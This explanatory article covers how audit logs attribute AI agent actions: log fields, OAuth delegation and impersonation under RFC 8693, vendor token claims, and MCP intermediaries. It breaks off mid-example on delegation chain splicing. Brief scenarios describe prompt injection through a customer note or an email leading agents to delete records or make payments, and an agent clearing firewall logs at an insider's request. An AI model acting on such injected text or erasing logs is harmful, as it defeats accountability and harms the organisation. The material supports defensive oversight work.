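# How audit logs attribute the actions of AI agents

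## How an agent's action comes to carry a person's name

An audit log records who did what on a computer system and when, such as which person or program opened a file, changed a setting or deleted an account. Security staff consult it after something has gone wrong, and auditors use it to check that only the right people touched sensitive data. AI agents make these logs harder to interpret. An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and does it through other software, for example by sending an email or updating a database. The agent needs access to that software, and very often it uses someone else's. The email server or database then records that person as the one who acted.

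Attribution means linking a logged action to the person who authorised it, the software that carried it out and the particular run of that software. A log entry can contain the correct value for one of these and leave the other two blank.

### What a log entry holds

The contents of an audit log entry are fairly standard. Audit records are covered by control AU-3 in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a widely used catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Tarleton State University's *AU-3*, which applies the control to the university's own systems, requires a record to establish the type of event, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome, and the identity of anyone or anything associated with it. An earlier version of a related NIST standard, shown in CSF Tools' *03.03.02*, required organisations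 to trace actions uniquely to individual users so that those users could be held accountable. The current wording requires the identity of "individuals, subjects, objects, or entities", and the name of a program's account would seem to satisfy that.

In practice, an entry holds a time, a principal (any person, program or organisation that the system can identify and grant rights to), an action, a target, a source address and a description of the client software. *AuditLog*, the reference page for Google Cloud's log format, lists a field for each of the last five: the authenticated caller's email address, the method called, the resource affected, the caller's network address and the "user agent", a short text such as the name and version of a browser.

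Some of these fields are more trustworthy than others. The server directly observes the network address of the machine that connected to it, which may only be a relay. The caller writes the user-agent text, which Google warns is not authenticated. The principal comes from the credential, such as a password, key or token, that the caller presented to prove its identity or authority. The server checks this credential and records the name attached to it. This check does not establish who performed the action, although Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* says the logs record "the identity that performed the logged operations". Such a log attributes each action to whoever the credential names, as *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) points out, and most production audit logs work this way.

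### One grant of calendar access

People usually give software part of their access through OAuth, a standard that most large online services support. Before OAuth, people gave outside programs their passwords. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems this caused: the program had to store the password, it could reach far more than it needed, and the owner could not revoke one program's access without revoking access for all of them.

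Suppose Dana, a sales manager, wants a scheduling agent to manage her calendar. OAuth gives each party a role. Dana is the user (the "resource owner" in the specification). The scheduling agent is the client. The calendar company runs an authorization server, which checks who is asking and issues tokens, and a resource server, which holds the calendar and usually writes the log. The grant then goes like this:

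1. The agent sends Dana's browser to the authorization server and asks for permission to read and change her events.
2. Dana logs in there and approves the request. The agent never sees her password.
3. The authorization server sends her browser back to the agent with a short code.
4. The agent trades that code for an access token, a string that stands for what Dana approved and for how long.
5. The agent sends the token to the resource server with each request. The resource server checks that the token is valid and does what the request asks.

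The access token is normally a bearer token. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines this as a token that any holder can use in the same way as any other holder, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. If the agent passes the token to a second program, or a thief copies it and uses it, the resource server still receives a valid token for Dana's calendar.

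Two details of the design matter for logs. The authorization server can also issue a refresh token, which the agent uses to get new access tokens after the old ones expire, so Dana need not be present when the agent acts. Hardt's specification also doesn't cover how the authorization server and the resource server interact. The authorization server can identify the client it gave the token to, but how the company built the two servers determines whether the resource server receives that information and logs it.

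### Four ways an agent gets access

An organisation can give the agent its own identity by registering it as a principal, issuing it keys, and granting it rights as it would a new employee. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends that developers build each agent as a distinct principal with unique keys or certificates. OAuth has long had a grant type for software that acts on its own behalf, and several vendors now sell identities made specifically for agents.

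The agent can instead hold a user's delegated OAuth token, as in the calendar case. This is called delegation if the agent keeps a separate, visible identity while using Dana's rights, and impersonation if the system receiving the token cannot distinguish the agent from Dana.

A third arrangement is the shared service account. A service account is made for software, and in many companies several programs and several people use the same one through a single long-lived key. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two of its identity specialists, says that such keys do not prove identity, since any person or service that has the key can use it. The post adds that people often leave these keys unprotected in configuration files, documents and logs.

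Finally, the agent can work inside a session the user has already opened. When Dana logs in to a website, the site gives her browser a session cookie, a string that the browser sends back with every later request so she doesn't have to log in again. An agent that drives her browser sends the same cookie. Similarly, a command-line agent that runs on Dana's laptop under her account can use any logins her tools have stored there. NIST describes this local arrangement as convenient and common, but objects that it undermines non-repudiation, the assurance that a person cannot credibly deny an action recorded as theirs. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, says that when an agent operates a browser, it is nearly impossible to tell the agent's actions from the user's.

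### A record deleted at 02:00

Dana's company also runs an agent called crm-tidy, which merges duplicate customer records and removes dead ones. At 02:00 one night it deletes customer 4182, who is a live customer with an open order. The database writes one line. Here, simplified, is that line under each of the four arrangements:

```
OWN IDENTITY
02:00:07  principal=crm-tidy          action=delete  target=customer/4182
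          ip=10.0.4.17   software="crm-tidy/2.1"

DANA'S OAUTH TOKEN
02:00:07  principal=dana@example.com  action=delete  target=customer/4182
          ip=10.0.4.17   software="crm-tidy/2.1"   oauth_client=crm-tidy

SHARED SERVICE ACCOUNT
02:00:07  principal=svc-sales         action=delete  target=customer/4182
          ip=10.0.4.17   software="python-client/1.4"

DANA'S BROWSER SESSION
02:00:07  principal=dana@example.com  action=delete  target=customer/4182
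          ip=10.0.9.52   software="Chrome"
```

| Arrangement | Who authorised it? | Which software did it? | Which run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own identity | No answer | crm-tidy | No answer, unless every run gets its own identity |
| Dana's OAuth token | Dana granted the access | crm-tidy, if the log keeps the client's identifier | No answer |
| Shared service account | No answer | Any program that holds the key | No answer |
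| Dana's browser session | Dana, apparently | A browser | No answer |

Logging an action under the agent's own identity shows most clearly which software acted, but it doesn't identify any person. In one scenario from the Australian guidance, a company lets an agent install patches on its machines and gives it broad permission to change files. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it. A log entry naming the agent would be accurate, but it would not mention the insider.

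With the OAuth token, the log line names Dana, but it doesn't show that she asked for this deletion or knew of it. She approved a grant of access, perhaps months ago. The client identifier distinguishes the agent from Dana, but a log may not keep it. Google's format has a field for this identifier, described as the application acting on behalf of the user, and another that Google fills in when the caller is an agent. Even when a log keeps the identifier, South considers it weak evidence, because it may identify only a general chat application that runs many different agents, and some servers let any program register for an identifier without tying it to an accountable developer.

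South writes that systems "often" log an agent's call indistinguishably from the user's own action. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) go further in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, arguing that an agent using a person's credential is indistinguishable from that person in every downstream log. They offer no measurements, and their company, Aurite AI, builds software for governing agents. Their claim fits the browser session well, as it does the case where Dana hands over her password. It is too strong for OAuth tokens, because a log that keeps the client identifier does show a difference between the agent's call and the user's own action.

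When the agent uses the service account, the log identifies neither Dana nor the agent. Six programs may hold the key to svc-sales, along with the engineer who set it up and once copied the key to a laptop. The user-agent text narrows the caller to something written in Python, but the caller chose that text. When the agent uses Dana's browser session, the database writes the same log entry it would have written if Dana had stayed up late and clicked "delete" herself. The hour is suspicious, but an investigator could learn little else from the entry.

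None of the four lines identifies the run. A run is one execution of the agent, from when it receives a task to when it stops, with its own instructions and inputs. crm-tidy may have run forty times that night, with several runs at once. Unless somebody designed the credential or the log to include a run identifier, all forty runs look the same from the database.

### Why an investigator needs all three answers

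The next morning the customer complains, and somebody has to work out what happened. Dana may have told the agent to remove the customer, by mistake or on purpose. Version 2.1 of crm-tidy may have a fault in how it decides that a record is dead. Or a note in one customer's file may have contained text that the model treated as an instruction, an attack known as prompt injection. Each cause needs a different remedy, but the log line would be the same in all three cases.

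The company can use the name of the person who authorised the action to ask them about it and, if necessary, withdraw their access. The identity of the software shows what to repair or switch off, and whether other departments that use it should check their own records. Identifying the run lets the company find the instructions the agent received, the text it read, and everything else it did before it stopped, which is the list of things to undo. Running the agent again is no substitute for tracing the original run, because a second run without problems would not show that the first had none. The Australian Cyber Security Centre cautions that identical prompts may still produce different actions, since the model's output varies by chance and the material it reads also varies.

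NIST's planning work makes similar distinctions. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) list linking users to agents and linking actions to the non-human identity as separate areas of work, and ask how to bind an agent's action back to a human authorisation. They also leave open whether an agent's identity information should be fixed or last only as long as a task, which is close to the question of runs. South is more definite, and wants logs to record both which specific agent instance performed an action and who authorised it.

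Most agent systems keep their own record, usually called a trace, of the prompts, the model's output and each tool the model called. If the trace of run 23 shows a call to delete customer 4182, it seems clear that the agent made the deletion.

To trace a deletion to a particular run of an agent, an investigator has to match the agent's trace with the database's log. The investigator can do this reliably if the same value, such as a request number, appears in both. Otherwise, the investigator has to match on time and target, which works if only one run touched the record that night. It doesn't work if two runs tried to delete the same customer within a second of each other, or if the agent started a script that did the deleting. In the second case, the trace shows a script starting, the database shows a deletion by the account svc-sales, and the investigator can only guess that the two are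 connected. The Australian guidance raises this problem, noting that tools carry out many of an agent's actions and may operate outside the part of the system that the operator monitors.

A missing entry is even harder to interpret. If customer 4182 appears in no trace, that does not prove Dana did it, because the trace may be incomplete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), which sets out the evidence needed to support common claims about agents, holds that an operator can establish that a log is complete only by testing it against a record the agent does not write. Oswal and Cadeddu similarly argue that a log that the party under examination writes and stores itself is good enough for debugging but inadequate in a dispute.

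*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a design that distinguishes actions recorded independently from actions reported by the software running the agent. A separate component signs every call that uses a credential and, as it does so, records the agent, the person who authorized it, the action and the target. Edits to local files don't use a credential, so they don't pass through this component. The agent's harness, the program that runs the model and carries out its tool calls, can report these edits, but the design labels those entries "runtime-reported" so that nobody mistakes them for independent evidence.

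For customer 4182, the database's log entry is the record that the agent did not write. It shows that the deletion happened, when it happened, and whose credential was used. The trace may contain the instruction that led to the deletion. If nothing in the log entry links it to run 23, the company has good evidence of the deletion but only a plausible explanation of its cause.

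## What an OAuth token can record about a user and an agent

When an agent calls a database with an OAuth token, most of what the database can log about the caller's identity comes from that token. If the token names only Dana, the database cannot reliably add crm-tidy to the entry. OAuth has had a standard way to put both names in one token since January 2020, when *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) defined a procedure for trading one token for another. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, published the document as RFC 8693, the name most engineers use. The specification allows a token to carry both names, but whether a real token does depends on the company that issues it.

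### Impersonation and delegation in RFC 8693

RFC 8693 distinguishes impersonation, where the token identifies only the user to the receiving system, from delegation, where it also identifies the party acting for the user. An impersonation token names only the user even if it conveys only some of the user's rights or works only once. Other parts of the identity system might have information about the impersonation, but the standard doesn't require this.

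The standard expresses this difference through claims, which are named fields inside a token. It defines them for JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), a format that the issuer normally signs so that a recipient can detect any change. Four claims matter here:

- `sub`, the subject, is the party whose rights the token conveys, normally the user.
- `act`, the actor, is the party using those rights. It contains a `sub` of its own, which holds the actor's name.
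- `client_id` is the registered application that requested the token.
- `may_act` is a party that has permission to become the actor.

A `may_act` claim in a user's token shows that a particular agent was allowed to act for that user, but not whether it did.

### Alice's token goes in, and a new one comes out

Alice works with Dana, and she has asked crm-tidy to merge two duplicate records for customer 5120. The agent holds a token that represents Alice (the subject token) and another that represents itself (the actor token). Decoded, their claims look like this:

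```
SUBJECT TOKEN                          ACTOR TOKEN
{                                      {
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",    "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://login.example.com",    "aud": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "alice@example.com",            "sub": "crm-tidy",
  "scope": "customers:write",            "exp": 1780309800
  "exp": 1780309800,                   }
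  "may_act": { "sub": "crm-tidy" }
}
```

The `iss` claim gives the issuer, `aud` the system that should accept the token, `scope` the access it allows, and `exp` its expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. Both tokens are for the authorization server, so the customer database should refuse them. To get a token for the database, the agent sends both to the authorization server:

```
grant_type          urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
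audience            customer-db
subject_token       (Alice's token)
subject_token_type  urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt
actor_token         (crm-tidy's token)
actor_token_type    urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt
```

The authorization server checks that both tokens are valid. It can also compare the `may_act` claim in Alice's token with the name in the actor token, and refuse the exchange if they differ. If it approves, it issues a new token for the database. Had the agent left out the last two lines of the request, it could have received only an impersonation token, because the standard rules out delegation when there is no actor token. The two possible results look like this:

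```
IMPERSONATION                          DELEGATION
{                                      {
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",    "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "customer-db",                  "aud": "customer-db",
  "sub": "alice@example.com",            "sub": "alice@example.com",
  "scope": "customers:write",            "scope": "customers:write",
  "exp": 1780312460                      "exp": 1780312460,
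}                                        "act": { "sub": "crm-tidy" }

}
```

The database would merge the records with either token. It could then write one of these lines:

```
IMPERSONATION
10:14:22  principal=alice@example.com  action=merge  target=customer/5120

DELEGATION
10:14:22  principal=alice@example.com  actor=crm-tidy  action=merge
          target=customer/5120
```

The delegation line identifies both the person whose rights the agent used and the software that used them. Like Dana's grant, it doesn't prove that Alice asked for this particular change. It can also name the wrong actor. If the new token is a bearer token, as in one of the standard's examples, a thief who copies it will appear in the log as crm-tidy. The `act` claim shows whose actor token the authorization server accepted, but it doesn't show that the same party is now sending the request to the database. An issuer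 can reduce this risk by tying the token to a cryptographic key that the sender must prove it holds.

### The case for impersonation

Many services were built for human users and can't represent an agent separately. The customer database might have a permissions table with a row for each member of the sales team but none for crm-tidy. If crm-tidy presents a token that impersonates Alice, the database applies her permissions and blocks changes to any record she couldn't change herself. If crm-tidy used only its own identity, it would need enough access to serve the whole team, and the database couldn't limit it to the permissions of the person who assigned the task.

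Impersonation is also easier to set up, because the agent doesn't need its own credential. Ping Identity's *Token exchange*, the documentation for its PingAM server, says impersonation is for cases where separating the user from the client "isn't necessary". Delegation takes more coordination. HKU SPACE's *Implement on-behalf-of token exchange for multi-tenant agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway* warns that the agent's software, the authorization servers and the receiving services must all be set up consistently, and that a mistake in any of them "silently" weakens security.

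However, most of the argument about permissions applies equally to delegation. Both tokens name Alice in `sub`, so a database that reads only `sub` will apply her permissions either way, and the company can start logging `act` when it is ready. Microsoft did something similar in Entra, its identity service, by putting information about agents in new claims and leaving the existing ones unchanged. *How to Identify AI Agents in Entra Tokens using Facet Claims* points out that this lets customers keep their current checks. The stronger reason to choose impersonation is that the agent has no credential to present.

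A company that uses impersonation may still be able to identify the agent that acted, because the authorization server handled the exchange and may have recorded who requested it. An investigator would then have to match that record with the database's entry.

### Where the agent's name gets lost

RFC 8693 supports delegation but doesn't require it. Every token exchange must include a subject token, which identifies the user in this case, but the actor token, which identifies the agent, is optional. Even when the agent sends both, the authorization server decides whether to issue a composite token, which contains information about both parties. An agent could therefore identify itself correctly and still receive a token that names only the user.

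Even if the authorization server includes the agent in the token, the agent appears in the audit log only if the resource server records it. The standard covers how resource servers should treat the actor when they decide whether to allow a request, but it has no rule about audit logs. The guide to agent token exchange from WSO2, an identity software company, says only that a resource server "can" use the `act` claim to record which agent acted. A database with older logging code might copy only `sub` into its log, making the entry identical to one for an impersonation token.

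Some access tokens are opaque strings rather than JWTs, so the resource server must query the authorization server for the information associated with each one, a step called introspection. RFC 8693 also defines `act` for introspection responses, so the agent's name can still reach the log if the authorization server includes it.

A token may also leave out Alice's name. To protect privacy, the standard recommends including as little personal information as possible, which may mean using a pseudonym for the user. In one of its examples, the subject is `dgaf4mvfs75Fci_FL3heQA`. If a log records that value, only someone who can look it up in the issuer's records can identify the user.

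The log could also show crm-tidy acting for Alice after she had withdrawn her permission, because cancelling her original token doesn't automatically cancel the token that the agent received for it. Some systems cancel both, but the standard leaves that choice to whoever builds the system.

An authorization server may allow clients to exchange tokens without proving who they are. Jones and colleagues caution that anyone who steals a token can then trade it for others. A thief with Alice's token could leave out the actor token and obtain a new token that names only Alice.

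### What client_id identifies

Apart from the software's description of itself, the only sign of the agent in the log line for Dana's OAuth token was the client identifier, `oauth_client=crm-tidy`. RFC 8693 defines a standard claim for this value, `client_id`. Like South, McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, objects to treating it as the agent's name because several agents may share one client registration. McGuinness adds that the identifier also fails when a request passes through other services or a token crosses from one organisation to another.

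Suppose the company runs crm-tidy and two other agents inside an application registered as `sales-suite`. All three agents' tokens could have `client_id` set to `sales-suite`, but the `act` claim can identify each agent by name.

Neither claim identifies a run, unless the company gives each run a separate identity. RFC 8693 allows extra information about the actor inside `act`, so a company could add a run number there, but the standard doesn't define a field for one. Under McGuinness's proposal, recipients would ignore any such field they didn't recognise, unless another specification or their own policy gave it a meaning.

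The IETF group responsible for OAuth knows about this gap. At its meeting on 1 June 2026, participants discussed a proposal to separate the identifier of an individual instance from that of its class (IETF, *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03*, 2026). George Fletcher, who had reviewed the recent proposals on agents, said that representing agents would take a more capable mechanism than `sub` and `act.sub` (the `sub` inside `act`), and he also called audit a gap.

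### Adding consent and a label for agents

RFC 8693 assumes that the agent already has Alice's token. It doesn't explain how the agent got it or whether Alice agreed to let this particular agent act for her. Senarath and Dissanayaka (2025), in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, proposed a way to build her agreement into the process. Both work for WSO2. Their design changes the ordinary OAuth login as follows:

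1. The application sends Alice's browser to the authorization server and names the agent in a new field, `requested_actor`.
2. The authorization server shows Alice which application is asking, which agent will act, and what access it wants.
3. If Alice approves, the server issues a short-lived code tied to her, the application and the agent.
4. The application returns the code together with the agent's own actor token.
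5. The server checks that the actor token belongs to the agent Alice approved. It then issues a token with Alice in `sub`, the application in `azp` or `client_id`, and the agent in `act`.

This design requires the `act` claim. Its tokens would be better evidence than those from a plain exchange, because they would connect Alice's approval to a named agent. The detailed rules are weaker than the outline, though. They make the consent screen optional ("MAY") and only recommend ("SHOULD") that it identify the agent. A server could follow the rules and issue a token naming Alice and crm-tidy even if Alice had never seen the agent's name. Her approval would also cover a type of access, such as changing customer records, rather than each change.

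Senarath and Dissanayaka posted the latest version of their draft on 25 August 2025. It expired on 26 February 2026, and the IETF lists the draft as no longer active.

McGuinness's OAuth Actor Profile, dated 30 April 2026, concentrates on describing the actor more precisely. It would require an `iss` claim inside `act`, because two companies could each have an agent called crm-tidy. It also recommends a claim called `sub_profile`, which classifies the actor. IETF's *OAuth Entity Profiles* (2026), a companion draft, defines the claim and sets up a registry of permitted values. The actor in Alice's token would become:

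```
"act": {
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "crm-tidy",
  "sub_profile": "ai_agent"
}
```

With this label, an investigator could search a log for all actions by AI agents without first listing the agents' names. If the label is missing, the draft does not allow the recipient to guess the kind of actor. The draft leaves each organisation to decide whether crm-tidy may act for Alice.

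The Actor Profile is not a standard either. The IETF's page for the draft shows that McGuinness submitted it as an individual and that no working group had adopted it. Its first version was due to expire on 1 November 2026. It also has a lot of competition. Fletcher counted 32 drafts on agents and delegation in the six months before the June meeting, and the chair said that documents the group had already adopted would take priority. In the autumn, the group was still debating how to handle agents. Flanagan (2026) cautioned in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that a proposal does not become a standard just because the group discusses it.

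### What identity providers issue

Companies that sell identity services haven't waited for an agreed format. Auth0's *Agent Identity in Tokens* describes tokens that follow RFC 8693 and adopt parts of McGuinness's draft. WSO2 also follows RFC 8693, as does Ping Identity when a customer chooses delegation. The list of agent token claims from Microsoft has no `act` claim. Okta's general token exchange doesn't issue one either, according to TrueFoundry, which sells a platform for running agents. When an agent acts for a user, the two names appear in these places:

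| Identity provider | User | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Auth0 | `sub` | `act.sub` |
| WSO2 Identity Server | `sub` | `act.sub` |
| PingAM, with delegation | `sub` | `act.sub` |
| Microsoft Entra | `oid` | `azp` or `appid` |
| Okta, general token exchange | `sub` | `cid` |

Auth0's feature is in early access. A customer links an agent to a client registration, and Auth0 then names that agent in the tokens it issues to the client, including those from an ordinary login. Two agents that shared a registration would therefore presumably be hard to tell apart. Auth0 adds `sub_profile` only if the customer turns it on for each resource server. It also advises customers to check first how their services read `sub`, because an agent acting on its own behalf appears there. Its sample tokens leave out the `iss` inside `act` that McGuinness's draft requires, although its list of claims includes it. Auth0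 also offers a custom exchange in which the customer's own code sets the actor by calling `setActor()`, so the accuracy of the name depends on that code.

Microsoft Entra's on-behalf-of flow uses a different procedure from RFC 8693, as Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* shows. The token identifies the user in `oid` and the agent in `azp` or `appid`, depending on the token's version. Tokens for ordinary applications also use `azp` or `appid`, so Microsoft marks the caller as an agent by including the number 11 in another claim, `xms_act_fct`. This claim can hold several numbers in any order, such as "3 9 11", so a search for entries where it equals 11 would miss some agents.

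Entra also lets an agent have its own user account. Vasilevitzky and Elkabas decoded a token for an agent using such an account. Its `idtyp` claim, which gives the type of subject, was `user`, and its `oid` claim identified the agent's user account. An investigator who had only those two claims could easily mistake the agent for a person. According to Microsoft's documentation, the number 13 in `xms_sub_fct` marks a user account that belongs to an agent. Microsoft also recommends that resource servers log the identifier of the agent's parent application, which Microsoft's own sign-in logs include when it is available.

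The `cid` value in Okta's tokens identifies a client and has the same limits as `client_id`. According to Okta's *Set up imported AI agent token exchange*, customers must subscribe to Okta's separate service for agents before they can use the agent exchange.

Support for RFC 8693 came slowly. The developer blog youngju.dev (2026) reports that Keycloak, an identity server, has officially supported standard token exchange only since version 26.2. *FusionAuth Adds OAuth Controls for Customer AI Agents* (Cyber Jack, 2026) reported in November that FusionAuth, another identity provider, had added it for agents in version 1.70. API Evangelist finds that the major identity platforms support token exchange but that published descriptions of online services almost never mention it. A customer may therefore have to ask a service's operator whether the service accepts tokens that name an agent and whether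 it logs the name.

Apart from the token that Vasilevitzky and Elkabas decoded, this evidence comes mostly from documentation. The documentation describes what vendors intend their tokens to contain, but a customer's settings can change what they contain.

### When sub and act are the wrong way round

Some developers put the names in the opposite places. Saif, in *How to safely let AI agents act on behalf of users*, a tutorial for programmers, gives a sample token with the agent in `sub` and the user in `act`:

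```
SAIF'S TUTORIAL                        RFC 8693
{                                      {
  "sub": "agent:infrabot",               "sub": "user:eng123",
  "act": { "sub": "user:eng123" }        "act": { "sub": "agent:infrabot" }
}                                      }
```

The tutorial's code for services that receive such tokens reads the agent's name from `sub` and the user's from `act.sub`, which works for tokens built the same way. If the company ran this code on Alice's delegation token, the token would pass the check for a missing user, because `act.sub` contains a name, and the log would record the merge with Alice as the agent and crm-tidy as the user.

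The prefixes `agent:` and `user:` make the mistake easy to spot in Saif's example, but many real identifiers are strings of random characters. An agent in `sub` also doesn't always mean that someone reversed the claims, since Auth0 correctly puts an agent there when the agent acts without a user. To interpret an entry, an investigator needs to know which authorization server issued the token and what that server puts in each claim. A resource server can make this possible by logging `iss` and keeping `sub` and `act` under their original names, instead of saving only its own interpretation as "user" and "agent".

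## How attribution is lost when requests pass through several services

When crm-tidy merged records for Alice, it called the customer database directly. Many agents instead reach business applications through another program, which adds a hop, a step at which a request passes from one agent or service to the next. If crm-tidy did this, the other program would call the database, and the credential it sent would determine whether the database's log still named Alice and crm-tidy.

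The program in the middle is often a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server. MCP is a widely used standard for connecting AI models to tools and data. An MCP server offers tools such as "update a customer" and contacts the application that carries out the action. The agent connects to the server through an MCP client, which is usually part of the agent's own software.

### One request under three designs

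Suppose Alice asks crm-tidy to correct the phone number of customer 6033. The agent calls crm-tools, an MCP server that her company runs, and crm-tools calls the customer database. The company could have built crm-tools in any of these ways:

- **Token passthrough.** The agent sends a token meant for the database. The MCP server forwards it without checking that the token was issued for the MCP server.
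- **Shared server credential.** The MCP server checks the agent's token, then logs in to the database with its own service account, whoever the user is.
- **Fresh token exchange.** The MCP server trades the agent's token for a new one meant for the database, using the RFC 8693 procedure.

Simplified, the two logs would look like this:

```
TOKEN PASSTHROUGH
crm-tools    11:02:15  principal=unknown  tool=update_customer
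customer-db  11:02:15  principal=alice@example.com  action=update
             target=customer/6033  ip=10.0.7.30

SHARED SERVER CREDENTIAL
crm-tools    11:02:15  principal=alice@example.com  actor=crm-tidy
             tool=update_customer
customer-db  11:02:15  principal=svc-crm-tools  action=update
             target=customer/6033  ip=10.0.7.30

FRESH TOKEN EXCHANGE
crm-tools    11:02:15  principal=alice@example.com  actor=crm-tidy
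             tool=update_customer
customer-db  11:02:15  principal=alice@example.com  actor=crm-tools
             prior_actor=crm-tidy  action=update
             target=customer/6033  ip=10.0.7.30
```

The passthrough lines apply when the token names only Alice and crm-tools can't read it. If the token also named crm-tidy, the database could log the agent, but it would still identify crm-tools only by its network address. The exchange lines apply only if the authorization server issues delegation tokens and the database logs every identity named in them.

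With the shared credential, an investigator starting from the database has to find the matching entry in the crm-tools log, which can be as uncertain as matching a deletion to an agent's trace. None of the designs identifies the run.

### Why MCP forbids passthrough

The Model Context Protocol's authorization specification of 18 June 2025 prohibits servers from accepting or forwarding tokens meant for another service. The 28 July 2026 version, *Authorization*, keeps this rule.

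The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* advises against letting an MCP server accept tokens issued for another service and forward them to that service, partly because this makes requests harder to trace. The MCP server may be unable to tell its clients apart, and the receiving service's log may attribute a request to a different source and identity instead of the MCP server that forwarded it.

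MCP enforces the rule through audience checks. The client must name the MCP server in a `resource` field when it requests authorization and again when it requests the token. An authorization server that supports this field ties the token to the named MCP server, normally through the `aud` claim. The MCP server must reject any token that wasn't issued for it.

This means crm-tools accepts only tokens that a trusted authorization server issued for it, so it can log the user and client named in each token. If the database also checks audiences, a thief who copied a token from crm-tools couldn't use it at the database. The thief could still use it at crm-tools, because an audience check limits where a token can be used but doesn't verify who is sending it.

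These rules don't cover every MCP server. Authorization is optional in MCP, and servers that run on the user's machine and communicate over standard input and output are supposed to take credentials from their environment instead. The 2026 version also changed what a server can log about its clients. Composio's *The MCP 2026-07-28 Update* explains that MCP no longer has protocol sessions and that each request now includes the client's name and version. The client supplies both values, so they are no more reliable than a user-agent string. A server that used to group an agent's calls by session identifier now needs another value to group them by.

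### What servers send instead

The ban rules out one credential but doesn't specify which one crm-tools should use. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations*, a server that calls another service "may act as an OAuth client" to it, with a separate token from that service's authorization server. The 2025 version has the same sentence. It doesn't explain how the server should get a token for the user whose request it is handling.

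The blogger peteski22 argued in *MCP's Identity Crisis* that this gap pushes developers towards fixed credentials. When they started, Grafana's official MCP server loaded a service account token, GitHub's loaded a personal access token and Stripe's loaded a secret key. All requests through one copy of a server then had the same identity. GitHub's log would name Alice if she ran her own copy of the GitHub server with her own token, but if a whole team shared one copy of the Grafana server, Grafana's log would name the service account.

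A draft of the specification let the server send the user to a web page to approve access. peteski22 pointed out that a scheduled job has nobody to open the page and that many company networks would block it.

The blog post's alternative is "validated passthrough", in which the server checks the token's issuer, audience and expiry before forwarding it. A developer's post on GitLab, *Token passthrough violates MCP specification*, makes a similar case for passthrough in a server that turns existing web services into MCP tools. With passthrough, the existing service receives the real user's token and can apply that user's permissions, whereas most such services don't support delegation.

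This objection has some merit on audit grounds. A shared credential complies with the ban on passthrough but leaves Alice's identity out of the database's log, whereas passthrough would have kept it there.

 

MCP's audit reasons concern identifying the intermediary service, while the two developers want to identify the user. If a company's database can't accept delegation tokens, the company has to choose which of the two names its database log will record. A shared credential leaves out the user's name, but crm-tools can send a request number that both systems log, so that their entries can be matched.

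### When the named user didn't cause the action

Even a log that names Alice, crm-tidy and crm-tools doesn't show that Alice's request led to the change. One of the agents may have been a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes the payment request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user allowed only reading, and the finance agent pays with a valid credential. The payment service can authenticate its caller, but it can't determine that an email caused the payment. Its log could correctly name the user and both agents but omit the email's author.

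*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) offers a formal test for such cases. Let C₀ be the set of operations and targets that the user authorised at the start. Each hop may keep or shrink the set but never enlarge it, so Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ. If C₀ contains only "convert file r", then "write file r" can't be part of the user's request, whichever program performs it. An action outside C₀ counts as the deputy's own. Some such actions are harmless, such as a compiler updating its own statistics file. An action counts as a confused deputy's if the requester chose its target but had no right to cause the action.

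An investigator could apply this test only if somebody had recorded C₀ in enough detail. Alice's token had the scope `customers:write`, which covers nearly anything crm-tidy might do to a customer record. If a malicious note made the agent change the wrong phone number, that change would pass the test.

Some MCP servers can also create this problem by using one fixed client identifier with an outside service, whichever MCP client made the request. Model Context Protocol describes an attack that exploits this. The attacker registers a client with the MCP server and sends a user a link. When the user opens it, the outside service finds a cookie from the user's earlier approval and skips the consent screen, and the attacker gains access as that user. The service's log would then show the same user and client identifier for the attacker's requests as for the user's own. MCP requires these servers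 to get the user's consent separately for each client.

### Nested act claims

The fresh exchange kept both programs' names by putting one `act` claim inside another:

```
{
  "sub": "alice@example.com",
  "aud": "customer-db",
  "act": {
    "sub": "crm-tools",
    "act": { "sub": "crm-tidy" }
  }
}
```

The outermost `act` identifies the current actor, crm-tools. The `act` nested inside it identifies the previous actor, crm-tidy. A longer delegation chain would add more nested `act` entries.

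RFC 8693 requires the database to consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor when deciding whether to allow the request. Earlier actors are "informational only". The database may log them, but the standard provides no way to verify them, so the database must trust the authorization server that signed the token. That server may have copied the history from an earlier token.

RFC 8693 also doesn't specify how to record an actor that exchanges a token and then exchanges the result again, perhaps to narrow its access. Binula, a developer, described this case on the IETF's OAuth mailing list. The second token listed the same actor twice, with one entry nested inside the other, and Binula asked whether servers should keep the duplicate or merge the two. An investigator who counted the entries could mistake one agent that renewed its token for two separate hops.

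### The chain-splicing argument

In February 2026, Chiradeep Chhaya sent the same mailing list a more serious criticism, *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*. It argues that an agent can get an authorization server to sign a delegation chain that never happened. The example begins with two legitimate chains:

- Alice → Agent-X → Agent-Y
- Bob → Agent-M → Agent-N

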